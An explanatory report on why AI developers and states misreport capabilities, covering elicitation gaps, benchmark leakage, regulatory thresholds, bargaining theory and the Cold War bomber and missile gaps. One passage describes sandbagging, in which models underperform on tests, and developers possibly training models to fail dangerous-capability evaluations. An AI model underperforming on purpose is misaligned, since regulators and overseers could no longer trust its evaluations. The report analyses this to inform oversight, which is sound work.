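# Why States and AI Developers Overstate or Understate AI Capabilities, and How to Discount Their Claims

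## Who makes claims about AI capability, and for whom

Companies and governments regularly make public statements about what their artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. A company may announce that its newest model writes software as well as an experienced engineer, or that the model gives no real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. A defence ministry may announce that its drones can find targets without a pilot, or refuse to say whether they can. Investors use these statements to decide whether to buy shares, regulators to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, and rival governments to decide how hard to compete. The speakers know much more about their own systems than these audiences do, and they often gain when others think those systems are stronger or weaker than they are. Governments have exaggerated or hidden their bombers, missiles and economic output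 for similar reasons, and economists have developed theories about what a listener should believe when the speaker has something to gain.

A *capability claim* is a statement by a state or a developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI models) about what an AI system can or cannot do. The *audience* is whoever acts on the claim, and *private information* is what the speaker knows about its own capability that the audience does not.

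Many claims about current models rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the claims often go well beyond what the benchmark tests. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, separates abilities that a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstractions such as "reasoning" or "intelligence", for which a score is at best indirect evidence. One of its examples is Anthropic's description of Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Developers often support such claims with GPQA, a test of science questions.

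Different people also speak for the same developer. Its scientists write the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model), its chief executive gives interviews, and its lobbyists talk to legislators. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their motives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered.

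### Why outsiders cannot check most claims

Leading AI companies run internal models more capable than the ones the public can use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These models escape the scrutiny that released models get from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes. The paper examines the main American and European rules as they stood in January 2026. California and New York require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, but neither state requires the test data behind the summary or gives the regulator a way to verify it. In the European Union, developers don't have to provide the detailed report on a model until they put it on the market.

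Training is just as hard for outsiders to examine. Developers say little about the data they use, sometimes for good reasons such as security or trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted material. Without seeing the data, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model solved a test problem or remembered it. They also cannot rebuild a frontier model to find out, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

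Test results also depend on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and tuning that a tester uses to draw out what a model can do. The same model may fail a task when asked once in plain words and succeed when it has a code editor, time to reason and several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about one test configuration. In the paper's illustration, a tester makes nine such choices, each slightly worse than the best available, so that each preserves 90% of the model's performance. If the losses are independent, they multiply, leaving about 39% (0.9⁹). The paper acknowledges that real settings interact and can make up for one another, so this figure is not an estimate, but it shows how several small, defensible shortcuts could together produce a badly misleading score.

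Published reports often leave these choices out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation in their tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information also rarely lets a reader tell whether a result generalises beyond the test, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

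Some outside testers get access to a model before release, but the developer sets the terms. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get, often through a single connection shared with other testers and subject to a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

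*Open-weight models* are a partial exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and test the models, but the training data usually stays private.

Even with full access, a developer's claim that its model can do something is easier to check than a claim that it cannot. One demonstration can prove the first, but the second covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might ever try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Other things being equal, exaggeration is therefore easier to catch than understatement.

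### Misreporting and honest error

An *overstatement* is a claim that leads its audience to believe a capability is greater than the speaker's own evidence supports. An *understatement* leads the audience to believe it is smaller than that evidence supports. A speaker can do either without saying anything false through *selective disclosure*, which is publishing true results chosen so that the audience draws the wrong conclusion. For example, a developer might run twenty benchmarks and publish only the best five. *Silence* is making no claim at all. A speaker may stay silent out of habit or legal caution, or as part of *strategic ambiguity*, which is deliberately leaving rivals unsure whether the speaker has a capability or how advanced it is. The best-known version is *nuclear opacity*, in which a state has nuclear weapons, or lets the world believe it does, but never officially confirms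 it.

A claim can also be wrong because the speaker is wrong. Let θ stand for what a system can really do, s for the speaker's own best estimate of it, and r for what the audience takes away from the report. The total error then splits into two parts:

r − θ = (r − s) + (s − θ)

*Reporting bias*, r − s, is the difference between what the speaker reports and what the speaker knows. It is positive for an overstatement and negative for an understatement. The gap s − θ is measurement error, which even a perfectly candid speaker passes on. *Discounting* a report means correcting it for the expected reporting bias and for one's uncertainty about that bias. Misreporting is deliberate when the speaker knows that r and s differ and does not correct the difference, but it can also happen without intent. Stanford HAI allows that companies and researchers may overstate a model's abilities "intentionally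 or unintentionally" by reading too much into a narrow test.

Weak elicitation is a common reason for honest measurements to come out too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks and estimates their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours when each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). With 50 million tokens, the estimate for the same models rose to about 14 hours. AISI had said openly that its cap lowered the scores below what the models could do, so it was not misreporting. A developer that knew about the 14-hour estimate but published the 2-hour one without mentioning the cap would be understating its model's capability.

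Leaked test questions, by contrast, can inflate a model's scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four open-weight models by letting each continue writing after it had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, including one that reproduced a typing error in the original. Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four. When every leaked item was marked wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. That correction is harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those items without having seen them, but it also misses any leaks this method did not detect.

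Leakage of benchmark problems into training data is poor evidence of cheating on its own, because it can happen to any developer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark takes its problems from public code repositories, which many developers also use for training. All the leading models that OpenAI tested, including its own, could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions.

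Many academic papers understate AI capabilities, apparently without meaning to. Gringras and Salahshoor screened 18,574 papers that tested language models and found that the median paper used models 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time on a capability index. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on that index. In the few papers that stated when they ran their tests, the gap was smaller, at 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor blame the field's reporting norms and incentives, and do not accuse anyone of bad faith.

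One case falls between honest error and deliberate misreporting. A developer may suspect that stronger elicitation would reveal a dangerous ability, avoid the stronger test for that reason, and honestly report the estimate it has. The estimate then has no reporting bias, but it has measurement error that the developer chose not to reduce.

A model may also underperform by itself. In experiments, some models have done worse on tests than in other settings, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. *AI Deception* (2025) surveys the growing literature on deception by AI systems, treating the model as the sender of a misleading signal and the humans around it as the receivers. In this report, the sender is a person or an institution, and the claim is about the model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions that someone could intentionally train a system to do badly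 on dangerous-capability tests, and that developers might have an incentive to do so. This report covers that case because the developer would be misreporting through its model.

### What each audience can do

What a speaker gains from a false impression depends on who forms it.

| Audience | What it can do to the speaker | Direction it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Back down in a dispute; or speed up its own programme, steal, sabotage or strike first | Overstatement to deter; understatement to avoid provoking |
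| Regulator | Demand safeguards, delay or block a release, impose fines | Understatement of dangerous abilities |
| Investors | Supply capital or withdraw it; sue over false statements | Overstatement, up to the point of legal risk |
| Customers | Buy, pay a premium, or leave | Overstatement of useful abilities |
| Competitors | Give up a line of work; or copy it, hire away staff and race harder | Overstatement to discourage; understatement to protect a lead |
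| Own legislature | Vote money and contracts; or pass restrictive laws | Overstatement of usefulness; understatement of danger |

The regulator's row depends on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a law or a company's own policy requires extra safeguards or scrutiny. Developers have an incentive to understate a model's abilities because a model just below a threshold can be released without these extra requirements. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI firms to banks, which tend to game their supervisors' stress tests, and expects the firms to have considerable room to manipulate the information they share. Developers do not always act on this incentive. In 2025, several announced that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

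Customers and investors give developers a reason to exaggerate, partly because they have little information with which to judge claims. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that users keep relying on AI systems despite having limited information about their quality. A careless developer can then make the same promises as a careful one while spending less on keeping them. Brundage and colleagues expect this to put the careful developer at a disadvantage unless someone independent can tell the two apart.

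The table shows that claims made to rival states, competitors and legislatures can either overstate or understate capability, depending on circumstances. Formal models of bargaining cover claims made to rival states. Claims made to legislatures are more complicated, because a government department asking for money may do best by overstating the *other* side's capability.

A speaker could manage all this if each audience heard only its own message. Some channels allow that. A developer can send a regulator a confidential summary and tell investors something rosier, and nobody outside would see the difference. But every audience can hear a public statement. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude." An investor can take the remark as a sign that Anthropic's progress will compound,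 and a customer can take it as a recommendation for Claude as a programming tool. A competitor can take it as a reason to automate its own research faster, or perhaps to despair of catching up. A regulator may recall that Anthropic's safety policy lists AI that does AI research among the abilities that call for stronger safeguards. A member of Congress could cite the remark to support a subsidy or a licensing law, and an official in Beijing could cite it to request a bigger budget.

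No wording would have served Amodei equally well with all of his audiences. The phrase "very active role" could cover anything from routine coding to directing research, so each listener can decide how large a role it describes. Readers therefore cannot infer the direction of any bias just from knowing that a developer made the remark. They have to ask which audience mattered most to the speaker at the time, which may differ between a fundraising round and a legislative hearing.

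It also helps to ask what the speaker would lose if the claim were false. A statement is *cheap talk* if the speaker would be no worse off if it were false than if it were true. A *costly signal* is an act or statement that would leave the speaker worse off if the claim were false. Amodei's remark is close to cheap talk because it is so vague that it would be hard to prove wrong. Opening a model's records to an independent auditor is closer to a costly signal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that audits and certificates inform outsiders because they are costly to fake.

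## Why rivals have reason both to exaggerate and to conceal

The best-known account of why rival states misreport their strength comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which Fearon (1995) set out to explain why states fail to reach a settlement before fighting. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would have gained by agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement ends the war.

### A bargain that both sides should prefer

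In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 between them if they agree on a split. Either can instead go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner the whole $100. If each side is equally likely to win, war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is therefore better for both than war.

The same holds for other odds and losses. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the losses war would cause A and B. A would rather accept any share above p − a than fight, and B would rather give A any share below p + b than fight. Those limits are a + b apart, so if war causes any losses, both states prefer some bargain to war. This assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that the states can divide the thing in dispute. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold, the second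 because states can add money or other issues to a deal.

Now suppose each side is certain that it would win. War then looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives $80 to both. They can still agree if each side puts its own chances at 65%, because each then demands at least $45, but not at 75%, when each demands at least $55. With these costs, a deal is impossible only if the two estimates add up to more than 140%.

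If two states' estimates of their own chances of winning a war add up to more than 100%, at least one of them is wrong. Nationalism may carry leaders away, or analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts, but Fearon asked whether perfectly rational states could also disagree. They could if each had private information, such as its war plans or how well its army fights. But each side would know that the other had secrets, and by pooling what they knew, the two could find a bargain that avoids war. So ignorance alone doesn't explain war. Something must also keep the states from sharing what they know.

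Fearon argues that each state wants a good deal as well as a peaceful one, and can often get a better deal by misrepresenting its strength or its willingness to fight. A state may exaggerate these to deter challenges or win concessions. It may conceal them if the truth would leave it vulnerable or spoil its chance of a successful first strike, and it may also hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

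In this situation, a state can't get a better offer just by announcing that it is strong. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, so that A need only offer B a little over $30. If B could persuade A that B would win 80% of the time, A would have to offer more than $60. B loses nothing by making this claim, so it would make it whether its odds were 50% or 80%, and A, knowing this, ignores it. Fearon proves this for a simple game in which A makes a demand and B gives in or fights. Unless A picks its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Fearon allows for exceptions, such as states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation. Otherwise, to be believed, B has to do something a weaker state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its troops.

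Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. With the costs in the $100 example, Russia would demand about $80 and Japan about $30, which together exceed the $100 available. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. By most historians' accounts, it would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia kept refusing real concessions because it thought Japan would not dare to attack.

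### Why a strong state may act weak

Fearon thought it plausible that concealment helps cause wars, but he acknowledged that nobody had worked out the theory. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* supplied a model. In it, a challenger state knows whether it is strong or weak, but its opponent does not. The challenger demands a share of whatever is in dispute. The opponent can accept or go to war, and if it chooses war, it must decide whether to pay for extra forces. These are worth buying only against a strong challenger, so the opponent buys them only if it thinks the challenger is likely enough to be strong.

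A strong challenger wants to look strong during talks to get a better offer, but if the talks fail, it would rather have looked weak so that its opponent enters the fight unprepared. Earlier models mostly left out these competing incentives because they treated each side's chance of winning as fixed before the talks began.

Slantchev finds that a strong challenger will sometimes make the modest demand that a weak one would make. The slides for an earlier version of the model, which Slantchev (2008) also titled *Feigning Weakness*, give a numerical example in which the whole prize is worth 1:

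| | Large demand | Small demand |
|---|---|---|
| Share demanded | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Chance that the opponent refuses and fights | 70% | 27% |
| What war is then worth to a strong challenger | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Expected result for a strong challenger | about 0.41 | about 0.41 |

A strong challenger does better in a war that follows the small demand, because its opponent is unsure that the challenger is strong and puts less effort into fighting. The two demands are equally good for a strong challenger, and in equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its strategy) it makes the small one 30% of the time.

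In the same example, a challenger that passes up a show of strength gives the opponent evidence, though far from proof, that it is weak. The opponent starts out thinking the challenger is 70% likely to be strong. A weak challenger always makes the small demand, and a strong one makes it 30% of the time, so on seeing a small demand the opponent should lower that figure to (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3), or about 41%.

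A strong state feigns weakness less often as its advantage over an unprepared opponent grows. A larger advantage makes the deception more rewarding, but the opponent sees the danger too and arms as a precaution, even when it thinks the state is probably weak. Concealment also makes it harder for a state to judge its rival's strength. Once it has persuaded the rival that it is weak, it can't treat the rival's confidence as a sign of real strength, because the deception may be the only reason for that confidence.

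Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces had beaten the North Korean army and were deciding whether to occupy the North. China objected, but mostly through its own press and a diplomatic channel the Americans distrusted. At one point it said that South Korean troops could cross the border as long as American troops did not. American officials looked for the preparations that a serious threat would require and did not find them. In late November their command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, under orders to freeze whenever an aircraft passed overhead. These troops shattered the offensive the UN forces launched on 24 November.

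A visible Chinese army might have deterred the Americans, but it would also have been exposed to their air power. This trade-off fits the model well, but it is weaker evidence that China was still bargaining when it hid its troops, since a government that had already decided on war would have hidden them too. Slantchev concedes that war may have been unavoidable by November, and that his account leaves out the domestic politics of both countries.

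### Which secrets states choose to show

Japan and China both hid strength just before a war. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, look instead at long peacetime rivalries and argue that states sometimes benefit from revealing their secrets. The paper focuses on clandestine capabilities, which depend on a weakness that the rival doesn't know it has. Unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy has read about it, a method of breaking into the enemy's computers may be worthless once the enemy has fixed the flaw.

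In the *International Security* podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explained that the decision to reveal a capability depends mostly on whether the state has other ways of achieving the same effect and how easily the rival can fix the weakness that the capability exploits. A state should guard a capability most closely when it has no substitute and the fix is easy. It has less to lose by revealing one that it could replace and that the rival would need years to counter. A state that reveals a secret to end a crisis may gain only a couple of years before the rival repairs the weakness and can reopen the dispute.

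The article's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was good at this and kept it secret, because tracking gave it a warning of Soviet intentions that it could hardly get elsewhere, and it expected the Soviets to fix the problem quickly if they learned of it. The Soviets did learn of it, from a spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy. They then built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines close to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability, and this time its admirals described it in testimony to Congress, because they had come to believe that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines however much they knew. One former official said the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial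 power and convince them that it was too high to climb.

The case is useful because the country and the kind of capability stay the same while the expected Soviet response changes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Walker had already given away the original secret, so the Navy may also have had less to protect. Long thinks the later openness was fairly effective, but it is hard to separate its effect from that of the Soviet Union's other problems in those years.

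A state can also show what a weapon does and hide how it works. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) describe how the United States let the Soviets see in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft were real, while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. In *Article Review 145*, a review of the later article, Holmes (2020) recommends this approach and adds that crews will use a weapon badly if total secrecy keeps them from practising with it in realistic conditions.

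Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), replying to Green and Long in the journal's *Correspondence*, discuss the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. Diffusion can harm a capability's owner more than a countermeasure, which cancels the owner's advantage, because rivals and third states that acquire the capability can use it against the owner.

### When a lead invites attack

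A rival that can neither copy nor counter a capability may still attack before it matures. Some writers on AI argue that competition over the technology raises the risk of war in two ways. First, rival governments may disagree badly about who is ahead, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which algorithms it runs or how good the resulting models are. Second, a state that built AI far more capable than anyone else's might become so powerful that nobody could hold it to its earlier promises, so its rivals might prefer to fight while they still had a chance.

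The worry about promises corresponds to what Fearon calls a commitment problem. In a simple example based on his model, two states divide something worth 1 each year. Each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so receiving 1 every year forever is worth 10 today. The rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and an 80% chance from next year on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by 1, and the winner takes everything from then on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the rising state can offer it everything this year but cannot commit itself for later years, when it will leave the declining state only 0.1 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so the declining state attacks.

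Neither state in this example has misreported anything, and they agree exactly on how strong each is and will be. More openness about AI could therefore reduce the risk of war from rivals misjudging each other, but it could also show a state that it is falling behind and should act soon.

A good objection is that war between the leading AI powers, which have nuclear weapons, would do far more damage than the example assumes. If the damage to the declining state exceeded 4, it would do better to wait, even if it got nothing after the first year. Proponents can answer that a state that expects to lose its independence may accept enormous damage. But it would have to be sure that its rival was about to gain a large lead, and the secrecy around algorithms makes it hard to be confident of that. Fearon also points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of what makes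 it strong. A training method is easier to hand over than a province, although the recipient would need the computing power to use it. War is therefore less likely than the argument suggests, but a leading state still has a strong reason to understate how fast it is advancing.

### What predicts each direction

Whether a state or developer overstates or understates a capability depends largely on what a rival that believed the claim could do. The owner has reason to conceal the capability if the rival could copy it, counter it or strike before it was ready, but reason to display and exaggerate it if the rival could only concede. A state with little or nothing to hide can bluff without revealing secrets, though it may still provoke an arms build-up or an attack.

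The two theories of concealment seem to disagree because they concern different kinds of response. Green and Long expect more secrecy when the rival can respond cheaply, whereas in Slantchev's model a cheap response makes feints rarer. Slantchev's opponent can buy more troops without knowing what it faces, but the Soviets couldn't fix their submarines until they knew what was wrong with them. Secrecy can prevent a specific remedy, but it does little against a rival that prepares for the worst. Similarly, a government that suspects it is behind in AI can spend more on chips and researchers without knowing what its rival has discovered.

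An algorithmic advance, such as a training method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computing power, can be easy to copy. A rival with good engineers and enough chips might need only a short description, and could be using the method long before a shipyard could have delivered a quieter submarine. This gives the owner reason to hide the method, and perhaps the result too. A rival laboratory that learns of a tenfold reduction in computing power knows that a method exists and is worth looking for, whereas knowing that stealth worked did not tell the Soviets how to defeat it. There is less reason to hide a large data centre, because satellites can see it anyway and a rival would need money, power and chips to match it. States and developers should therefore be more willing to boast about their data centres than about their methods.

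When a developer announces an algorithmic advance, it may believe that its rivals already have the method or lack the chips to use it. It may also care more about another audience, such as investors, or be exaggerating. If it announces nothing, it may have nothing, but a developer with an important advance would often keep quiet too.

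## Exaggerated strength: the bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s many American officials and politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in weapons that could carry a nuclear bomb from one continent to another. They feared first a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In the summer of 1960 the US Air Force expected the Soviets to have about 200 ICBMs ready to launch a year later, but by then they had only four launchers. Soviet leaders did bluff, but American institutions with budgets at stake did much of the exaggerating.

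### Counting bombers at an air show

In April 1955, Western observers at the rehearsals for Moscow's May Day parade saw ten of the new Bison jet bombers flying together. According to the National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), the Air Force reasoned that if ten were flying, at least 17 existed, so production must have started about a year earlier than it had thought. It then calculated that the Soviets would build 247 by the end of 1957, whereas the previous estimate had been 50 in service by the middle of that year.

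That July, on the Soviet Union's Aviation Day, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers in three groups. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes that the Air Force again assumed about twice as many planes existed as had flown. By 1956, he writes, the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint forecast of the American intelligence agencies, allowed for 500 Soviet bombers within four or five years. Bird and Bird reprint his chapter in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

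According to a popular story, the Soviets flew the same planes past the reviewing stand more than once. In one version, ten bombers flew out of sight and came back with eight more, while in Arms Control Wonk (2012) the same ten passed six times. Kaplan traces the idea to intelligence analysts who speculated about it years later, and notes that nobody has confirmed it. The Soviets didn't need the trick to exaggerate their strength. If they simply flew every Bison they had, the display accurately showed their fleet and misled only viewers who assumed that a large reserve was on the ground.

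American analysts reportedly made the same assumption about an airfield. In July 1956 an American U-2 spy plane photographed about 30 Bisons at a base near Leningrad. By the usual account, analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not realizing that the whole fleet was parked at the base they had photographed.

The forecasts also rested on calculations about the Bison factory in Moscow. Analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs, assumed two shifts of workers who would get faster with practice, and added a second factory that nobody had seen. They arrived at about 500 bombers. The figure looked right because American targeting studies had concluded that the Soviets would need about that many to destroy all their presumed targets.

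Economists at the CIA, under Edward Proctor, used the planes' tail numbers to find the error. The Air Force believed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. Photographs showed numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, and the dates of manufacture left no time to build the missing planes. The factory was therefore building batches of five, and output was about half what the Air Force had supposed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. It also had money at stake, because a large Soviet bomber force was the best argument for a large American one. The Army, which competed with the Air Force for funds, sided with the CIA.

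By February 1960 few people in Washington were worrying about bombers. The agencies then expected the Soviet Union to have only 135 heavy bombers of all types that summer, according to the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

### From bombers to missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union truthfully announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Within weeks a new National Intelligence Estimate projected that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash effort. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence had in effect kept the number from its bomber forecast and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Even the CIA analysts who had refuted the bomber forecast accepted the missile forecast, because they still assumed that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to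 cripple the United States.

That November, in a secret report to President Eisenhower, an advisory panel under Rowan Gaither urged a much faster missile programme and a large rise in military spending. The panel relied on Air Force intelligence for its view of the Soviet threat. Eisenhower largely set the report aside, but its conclusions leaked to the press.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears. In February 1959 he declared that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and he reportedly also said that factories were turning them out like sausages. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), an internal CIA history that the agency kept secret for decades, describes how its analysts reacted. That winter the CIA's missile branch reported only limited new evidence on Soviet ICBMs, but in June the head of the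 branch and Proctor accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

In Fearon's bargaining game, the analysts would have ignored Khrushchev's boast, since he could have made it with no missiles. But the test and Sputnik had already shown that Soviet engineers could build the rocket. The boast added only a claim about quantity, which matched what the analysts already expected.

Soviet secrecy helped exaggerate the country's strength by hiding its failures. In October 1960 a new ICBM exploded during a launch attempt, killing or injuring hundreds of officials and test staff. Marshal Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, was among the dead, but Moscow Radio announced that he had died in an air crash, and the Soviet press never mentioned the explosion. American launch failures made the news, so anyone who compared the two programmes from public reports was comparing Soviet successes with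 American successes and failures.

### Who wanted a high number

A bluff works best on people who have their own reasons to believe it, and many people in the United States had reasons to believe Khrushchev's. One was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM. By the summer of 1958, the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, but Lanphier had heard from Air Force contacts that there had been many more. He told Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, who took him to see CIA director Allen Dulles.

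Dulles had the claim checked, and the investigators found nothing to support it. They suspected that Lanphier's sources were counting tests of shorter-range missiles, which the same American radar in Turkey could also detect. But Lanphier had a good argument. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so six tests were too few to fit the forecast of 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests. Over the following months, Dulles's staff came to believe instead that the forecast was wrong.

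Senator John F. Kennedy began warning of a missile gap in August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Most Senate Democrats took their figures from Symington, who took his from the Air Force, and they did not know about the U-2 flights. Eisenhower, who did, had also asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap. He was confident that the missile gap was no more real than the bomber gap, but he would not explain why in public because he feared exposing the flights.

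Kennedy kept talking about the missile gap after Dulles briefed him in July 1960, and historians still argue about whether he believed in it. He could have believed in it without ignoring the briefing, because the CIA was then forecasting about 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, and the United States had planned in 1957 to have 65 missiles by that year.

Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, had seen forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles. To allow for exaggeration, they checked whether their conclusions would hold with 250 or even 150. After 1958, however, RAND received only the Air Force's estimates and did not know that other agencies were forecasting as few as 50. The forecast of 500 was a hundred times too high, so even 150 was far too many.

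The Army and Navy made the lowest forecasts. Kaplan writes that few people at the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because both services stood to gain if the Air Force lost its case for thousands of missiles. Navy intelligence also had a poor record, having refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. These were fair reasons for suspicion, though the Air Force had just as strong an interest in high forecasts. The suspicion led people to reject the best forecasts available.

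Budget rivalry explains why the services disagreed, but not why nearly everyone guessed too high. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its forecast of 150 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was also far too high. According to Parkinson and Potter, the estimates were wrong because no American agency knew that the Soviets had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBMs. The missile, which Americans called the SS-6, was reliable but enormous. It needed elaborate support facilities and a very cold fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. The Soviets preferred to wait for a smaller missile, but American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and assumed that deployment would follow.

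Americans were overestimating Soviet forces even before Khrushchev's boasts. Verrier (2023), in *Overestimating Soviet Airpower*, compares American assessments of Soviet jet fighters from 1945 to 1953 with production figures from Russian sources and finds that the assessments were too high.

### How satellites ended the argument

The missile forecasts were first doubted when the expected signs of a rapid Soviet build-up did not appear. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out a total of 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but when it met in August the total was 25. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only one, the test range, and rated four others as possible. CIA analysts also calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the predicted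 schedule could require up to half a million construction workers, but they had seen no sign of such an effort.

The Air Force answered that the missiles were in places no one had photographed. Officers at its Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, said in briefings that the Soviets had hidden missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Searches that found nothing could not disprove this claim. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were dismissing negative evidence as insufficient, which led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His complaint was sound, but large parts of the country remained unseen. On 1 May the Soviets had shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected launch sites, ending the flights over their territory.

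Later that August, an American reconnaissance satellite, Corona, returned its first film. That mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were blurrier than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and repeated passes let analysts begin to rule out possible missile sites.

The second source was Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was passing secrets to the CIA and the British. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. His word alone would not have settled the matter, since he could have been mistaken or planted, but the photographs supported it. That summer analysts identified two launch complexes, which they could compare with other suspected sites.

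In September the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers. Four days later Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, published the gist of the new figures.

The table compares successive forecasts of Soviet launchers with the actual counts, which come from Parkinson and Potter. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

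| Date of estimate | Launchers in | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
| September 1961 | mid-1961 (majority: September) | 10–25 | with majority | about 50 | 4 |
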